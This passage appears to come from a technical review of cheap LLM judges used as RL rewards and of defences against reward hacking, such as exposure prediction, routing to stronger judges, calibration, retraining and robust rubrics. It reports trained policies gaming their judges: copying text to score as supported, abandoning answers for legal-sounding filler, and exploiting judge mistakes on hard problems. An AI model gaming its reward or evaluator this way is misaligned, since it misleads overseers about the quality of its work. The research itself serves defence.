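If 80% of the policy's own sentences are supported and 98% of copied ones are, a response with no copying scores 0.80 and one that is half copied scores 0.89. The checker is correct to count a copied sentence as supported, but the reward ignores whether the response is useful. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this kind of reward reached a score of 98.9%, while its answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and the share that contained the correct answer fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

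The shortcut a policy learns depends on what the reward counts. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal questions and rewarded citations, legal vocabulary and length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because it had mostly stopped answering and instead wrote legal-sounding text, which earned more reward than a yes or a no. The share of questions with a usable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. On the 35 or so questions it still answered, it was right about two thirds of the time, compared with 56% of the questions it answered before training.

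## What makes a cheap judge harder to exploit?

A cheap judge makes mistakes, and a policy can exploit only the ones it comes across. A developer can look for the likely mistakes before training, get a second opinion on doubtful verdicts during training, or retrain the judge as the policy changes. Researchers have tested these defences mostly on mathematics, or with a language model in place of a human expert, so the evidence about soft constraints is indirect.

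### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

A list of a judge's weaknesses doesn't tell a developer which ones matter. In the CHERRL experiments, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus for good wishes on VerInstruct, probably because it almost never wrote any. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this idea into a measurement that a developer can make before training. They call it exposure:

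$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

N is the number of responses in a training step, p is the share of the policy's responses that have a given flaw, and f is the share of those flawed responses that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is N × p × f, the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

Suppose the shop's judge wrongly passes 80% of cold apologies that open with "We're so sorry" and 30% of cold apologies that offer a voucher. Out of 1,000 apologies, the policy writes 10 of the first kind and 100 of the second. The judge wrongly passes 8 of the first kind and 30 of the second, and these counts are their exposures. The policy should therefore learn to offer vouchers first, even though the judge catches most of those apologies.

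Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy and seven judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. They studied 14 known kinds of response that contain no solution but fool some judges. The policy wrote such responses by itself only 19 times in about 175,000, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to write each kind at a controlled rate. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy then exploited the judge.

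| Measured before training | Runs in which it picked out the first weakness exploited |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| How often the judge accepts the flaw | 6 of 12 |
| How often the policy writes the flaw | 2 of 12 |

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

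The researchers also wrote down predictions for ten further runs, and nine were right. In four of these runs, they blocked one weakness with a rule. When they blocked the weakness that the policy had exploited in the original run, the policy found another only 10 or 20 steps later than it had found the first, so a developer who fixes only the most exposed weakness gains little time.

Policies exploited judges only on hard problems. When most responses in a group fail, a response that wrongly earns a reward is often the only one rewarded, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. The advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. By the same reasoning, if a policy rarely writes warm responses, the judge that scores warmth needs the most careful checking.

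Screening the judges took only 4,000 responses from the policy, about 5% of what one training run generates, and about 12 hours on one small processor. But grading warmth would also need human labels, because there is no answer key to check the judge against.

Exposure can rank only the weaknesses that a developer already knows about, and it predicts only which one will be exploited first. In several runs, a second weakness, usually one that the judge accepted more often, later replaced the first. The researchers planted the flaws in a single small policy, so the method still needs to be tested on flaws that arise naturally.

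### Searching for unknown mistakes

A developer can also search for mistakes that nobody has listed. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) presents REFORM, which uses the reward model's own scores to find responses it misjudges. While a language model writes a response, those scores guide the choice among the most likely next tokens. REFORM then trains the reward model on the responses it misjudged. For the apology, a developer could search for wording that raises the score of a cold response without making it warmer.

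The search happens before the policy's training, so it adds to the fixed cost F but not to the cost per response. The published code considers five candidate tokens at each step and writes up to 512 tokens. If the reward model scores every candidate, one response takes up to 2,560 scorings. That is practical for a small scalar model but not for a judge that reasons before each verdict.

The search may also miss text that a policy reaches after hundreds of training steps. Something other than the reward model has to establish that a high-scoring response is bad. If another language model makes that judgment, the retrained reward model may learn that model's mistakes.

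### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

During training, a small judge can grade everything while a stronger one checks the doubtful cases. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, do this with a small model that compares two responses and outputs both a preference and a measure of uncertainty:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}$$

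Here φ is a list of numbers that represents the pair of responses, λ is a constant, and Σ records how well the training data covered each kind of pair. The value of u is close to 1 for familiar pairs and higher for unfamiliar ones. If u exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to the strong judge.

Two apologies can be hard for a small model to rank because they are about equally warm, or because they are unlike anything it was trained on. A stronger judge can't help much with a near tie, but it may well do better on unfamiliar text. So Xu and colleagues use only unfamiliarity to decide which pairs to send to the stronger judge.

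To measure its uncertainty, the small judge has to grade every case, including those that go to the strong judge. If its cost per case is c, and 10% of cases go to a judge that costs 20 times as much, the average cost is

$$c + 0.1 \times 20c = 3c$$

This is three times the cost of the small judge alone, but only 15% of the cost of using the strong judge for everything.

The calculation is less favourable when the judges compare pairs of responses. For a group of eight responses, the small model compares all 28 pairs and the strong judge compares 2.8 on average. Together they cost 84c, or 10.5c per response. If one comparison costs as much as one score, that is more than ten times the cost of a small judge that scores each response separately. Xu and colleagues chose pairs because a scalar reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, which makes their uncertainty hard to define.

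A strong judge can be much more accurate than a small reward model. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer often has the more attractive style, DeepSeek-R1 picked the better answer 78.9% of the time, compared with 46.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The small model in the routing experiment was less accurate on the pairs with higher uncertainty, as the method requires. Sending those pairs to the strong judge worked better than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs, both on benchmarks and when training policies.

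But routing isn't always the best use of money, since Lail got better results for less from the smaller judge alone. Routing also misses confident mistakes. A cold apology made of stock phrases may look just like the small judge's training data, so the small judge would pass it without sending it to the strong judge. The cost can also rise during a run, because the policy's writing drifts away from that training data and more cases go to the strong judge. If 30% of cases went there, the average cost would be 7c.

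### Scores that match the chance of being right

A judge is calibrated if its scores equal the probability of being right. If it gives each of 100 apologies a 0.8 probability of being warm, about 80 of them should be warm. An ordinary judge may give 0.95 to a set of apologies when only 70% of them are warm, and the policy then receives too much reward.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, use a model with 26 billion parameters that answers a multiple-choice question about a response without writing any text. The reward takes three steps to compute:

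1. The model reads the response and gives a probability p that its final answer is correct.
2. It answers again with the options in the opposite order, and the two probabilities are averaged to cancel any preference for the first option.
3. A formula with two constants, a and b, corrects the average:

$$r = \sigma\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

The researchers fitted the constants to 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems, which gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. An average of 0.8 becomes a reward of 0.71, and 0.5 becomes 0.36.

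They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 100 steps with different rewards. Only the answer-key reward used the correct answers during training. The ordinary judge is the same size and had the same kind of correction, but its probabilities come from the model's usual next-token predictions.

| Reward | Score on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
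| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The policy trained with the calibrated judge did about as well as the one trained with the answer key. The calibrated judge's calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and the true share of correct answers, was 0.074 on the policy's own responses, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge. But the policies trained with these two judges differed by only 1.3 points, which could be chance, and Agnihotri and Kapoor didn't train a policy with an uncorrected version of their judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show that calibration improved the policy.

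There is a reason to doubt that it would stop reward hacking. The correction formula never changes the order of two scores. If the judge prefers a cold apology full of sympathetic phrases to a warm one, it will still prefer it after calibration. The size of the gap between them may change, but GRPO usually rescales that anyway. (This experiment used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

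The average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, so there was no sign of hacking. However, the run lasted only 100 steps, and hacking in CHERRL began as late as step 478.

Calibration can also fail when the task changes. On problems that the policy mostly got wrong, the average reward was 0.28, although only 17% of answers were correct. About 100 labels from the new task may be enough to fix this. On programming tasks, they reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. A shop would need human labels for each soft constraint, and new ones whenever the policy became much better or worse at meeting it.

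The judge uses less compute than one that writes out its reasoning, but it isn't small. Scoring 256 answers on a separate processor took 146 seconds of a 340-second training step. The correction adds almost no compute and would work with a much smaller judge. Researchers at the company that built the model ran the experiment once per reward.

### Fresh feedback between rounds

A penalty on drift failed to prevent hacking in the Meta and Yale experiment. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, let the policy drift and update the judge to keep up with it. Their method alternates between training and feedback:

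1. The policy trains against a cheap judge, called the proxy, until an expert's grades stop rising and begin to fall.
2. The expert writes detailed comments on a fresh batch of the policy's responses, and scores them.
3. The proxy learns from the comments, either through a new grading prompt or through fine-tuning.
4. Training continues with the updated proxy.

Qwen3-8B wrote short stories in one experiment, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments in the other. Each model also served as the proxy. The expert was a larger Claude model. The researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores to find the largest gain available, then measured how much of that gain the cheaper methods achieved.

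| Task | How the proxy learned | Share of the gain | Expert samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | no updates | 8% | – |
| Stories | new rubrics in its prompt | up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Stories | light fine-tuning | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | heavy fine-tuning | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Research plans | no updates | 39% | – |
| Research plans | new rubrics in its prompt | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
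| Research plans | fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning clearly worked better than rewriting the prompt. For research plans, new rubrics did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. They also saved fewer samples than one might expect, because most of the expert's work went into testing. Each rubric was based on only 10 graded responses, but comparing the candidates took 800, and each check for over-optimization took another 100. A warning sign that is easy to compute, such as the self-internalization gap, might reduce the number of checks.

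The expert's written comments mattered. When the researchers trained a scalar proxy on the scores alone, with as much data as in heavy fine-tuning, the policy over-optimized within 200 steps in every round. A proxy trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both. This fits the Meta and Yale finding that small judges held up better when they had learned from the teacher's reasoning. Human experts may also find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to score it consistently out of 100.

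Ye and Benton found that later rounds made the proxy more robust. When they retrained the story policy from the beginning, it reached the full gain with proxies from the second and third rounds, but not with a proxy trained only on the untrained policy's stories.

Expert feedback remains expensive despite the large savings. With the 50-fold saving, training still took about 3,000 samples, so training directly on the expert's scores would take about 150,000. If each story took a person ten minutes to comment on, that would be 25,000 hours of work. A 20-fold saving would still leave 1,250 hours, which is realistic for a large AI company but not for most organizations.

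The biggest weakness is that the same Claude model gave the feedback and measured the gain. If a policy learned to mislead Claude, that would count as a success, as happened for a while with gpt-oss. Human experts would have different weaknesses and would probably disagree with each other more.

### How long a trained judge stays accurate

A judge can also become outdated as newer models replace older ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers by the same model. Some judges were trained on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard math problems. Others were trained on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer in both orders.

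Judges trained on weak models' answers were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on strong models' answers. The same judges already showed a gap of 2.7 to 4.7 points before training, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Outdated training therefore does not explain all of the loss.

The gain from retraining is a better measure of how outdated a judge is. When judging strong models' answers, judges trained on such answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than judges trained on answers from older, weaker models. The gain was at most 2 points for judges that only imitated good verdicts, and at least 4 for those that also learned from bad verdicts through DPO. The retrained judges were also nearly as accurate as the old ones on the older models' answers, so a developer wouldn't need to keep the old judge.

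A shorter update would be cheaper than retraining. Singh and colleagues gave the outdated judges one pass through the strong models' answers, about a third of the full training. The table shows the judges' accuracy on strong models' answers.

| Judge | Outdated | Updated | Retrained from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
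| Mistral 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The update achieved about half of the possible gain for Llama and very little for the other two, so these scores don't support their conclusion that it removes most of the benefit of starting again. Ye and Benton had more success with repeated updates, perhaps because their proxies learned from the policy they were grading.

Judges also did worse on questions they hadn't trained on than on questions they had, by as much as 10.2 points, even though the answers were new in both cases. A developer usually knows which instructions a training run will use, so they can train the judge on those same instructions. The judge's accuracy on them will then overstate how well it grades answers to other instructions.

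These experiments used questions with known answers. The losses were smaller on a test of general knowledge (at most 1.8 points), so the effect depends on the subject. It could be even smaller for warmth if newer models don't express it very differently, but this needs testing.

### Making individual criteria harder to fake

The design of the reward can also limit what a policy gains from a judge's mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several such designs at Huawei. Their policy answered questions about images, but the judge read only text, so much of the method should also work for written instructions.

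In their rubrics, either code or a judge checks each criterion. Suppose the shop's apology has to say that the refund will arrive on 14 March. A language model, called the extractor, finds the date in the apology, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extractor never sees the correct date, so it can't copy that date into its answer by mistake. If the apology says only that refunds take a few days, there is no date to extract and the apology fails the criterion. This targets two of the mistakes Mahmoud and colleagues found: accepting a loose match and treating something unstated as stated.

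Yu and colleagues also hide the image from the judge, because a judge given the image may work out the answer itself and credit the response for it. Similarly, a shop could hide the customer's order record from its judge.

They tested these precautions by removing them one at a time. The table gives the judge's accuracy on ordinary responses, then the share of criteria it wrongly passed in three kinds of bad response.

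| Version | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Extractor sees the correct answer | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Judge sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| No code checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed, so a standard test would not have shown the benefit. But the precautions removed only a modest share of the errors. Responses written to fool the judge still succeeded 18% of the time. They fooled the extractor (21.4%) more often than the judge (13.7%), and a program can't correct a date that the extractor has misread.

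The last part of the design stops a response from making up for a serious failure with minor successes. If s_k is the score for criterion k and w_k is its weight, the reward is

$$R = m \sum_k w_k s_k$$

where m is normally 1. It drops to 0 if the response fails an essential criterion, only partly meets two or more of them, repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages. The apology that scored 0.66 under Rubrics as Rewards despite omitting the refund would score nothing under this rule. The rule needs no extra calls to the judge, but it has a cost in learning. If every apology in a group omits the refund, they all score 0, and the policy learns nothing about warmth from that group.

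On average across 15 tests, policies trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than policies rewarded only for correct final answers. The researchers didn't train a policy on an ordinary rubric for comparison, so this gain could come from the extra criteria rather than the precautions.

A soft constraint such as warmth has no value to extract and no correct answer to hide, so the judge gets the criterion and can give no credit, half credit or full credit. Asking about each constraint in a separate prompt may make the judge's verdicts more precise, as it did in the TinyJudge pilot. Making warmth essential would make each verdict matter more, since one false negative would cancel the whole reward and one false positive would allow it.
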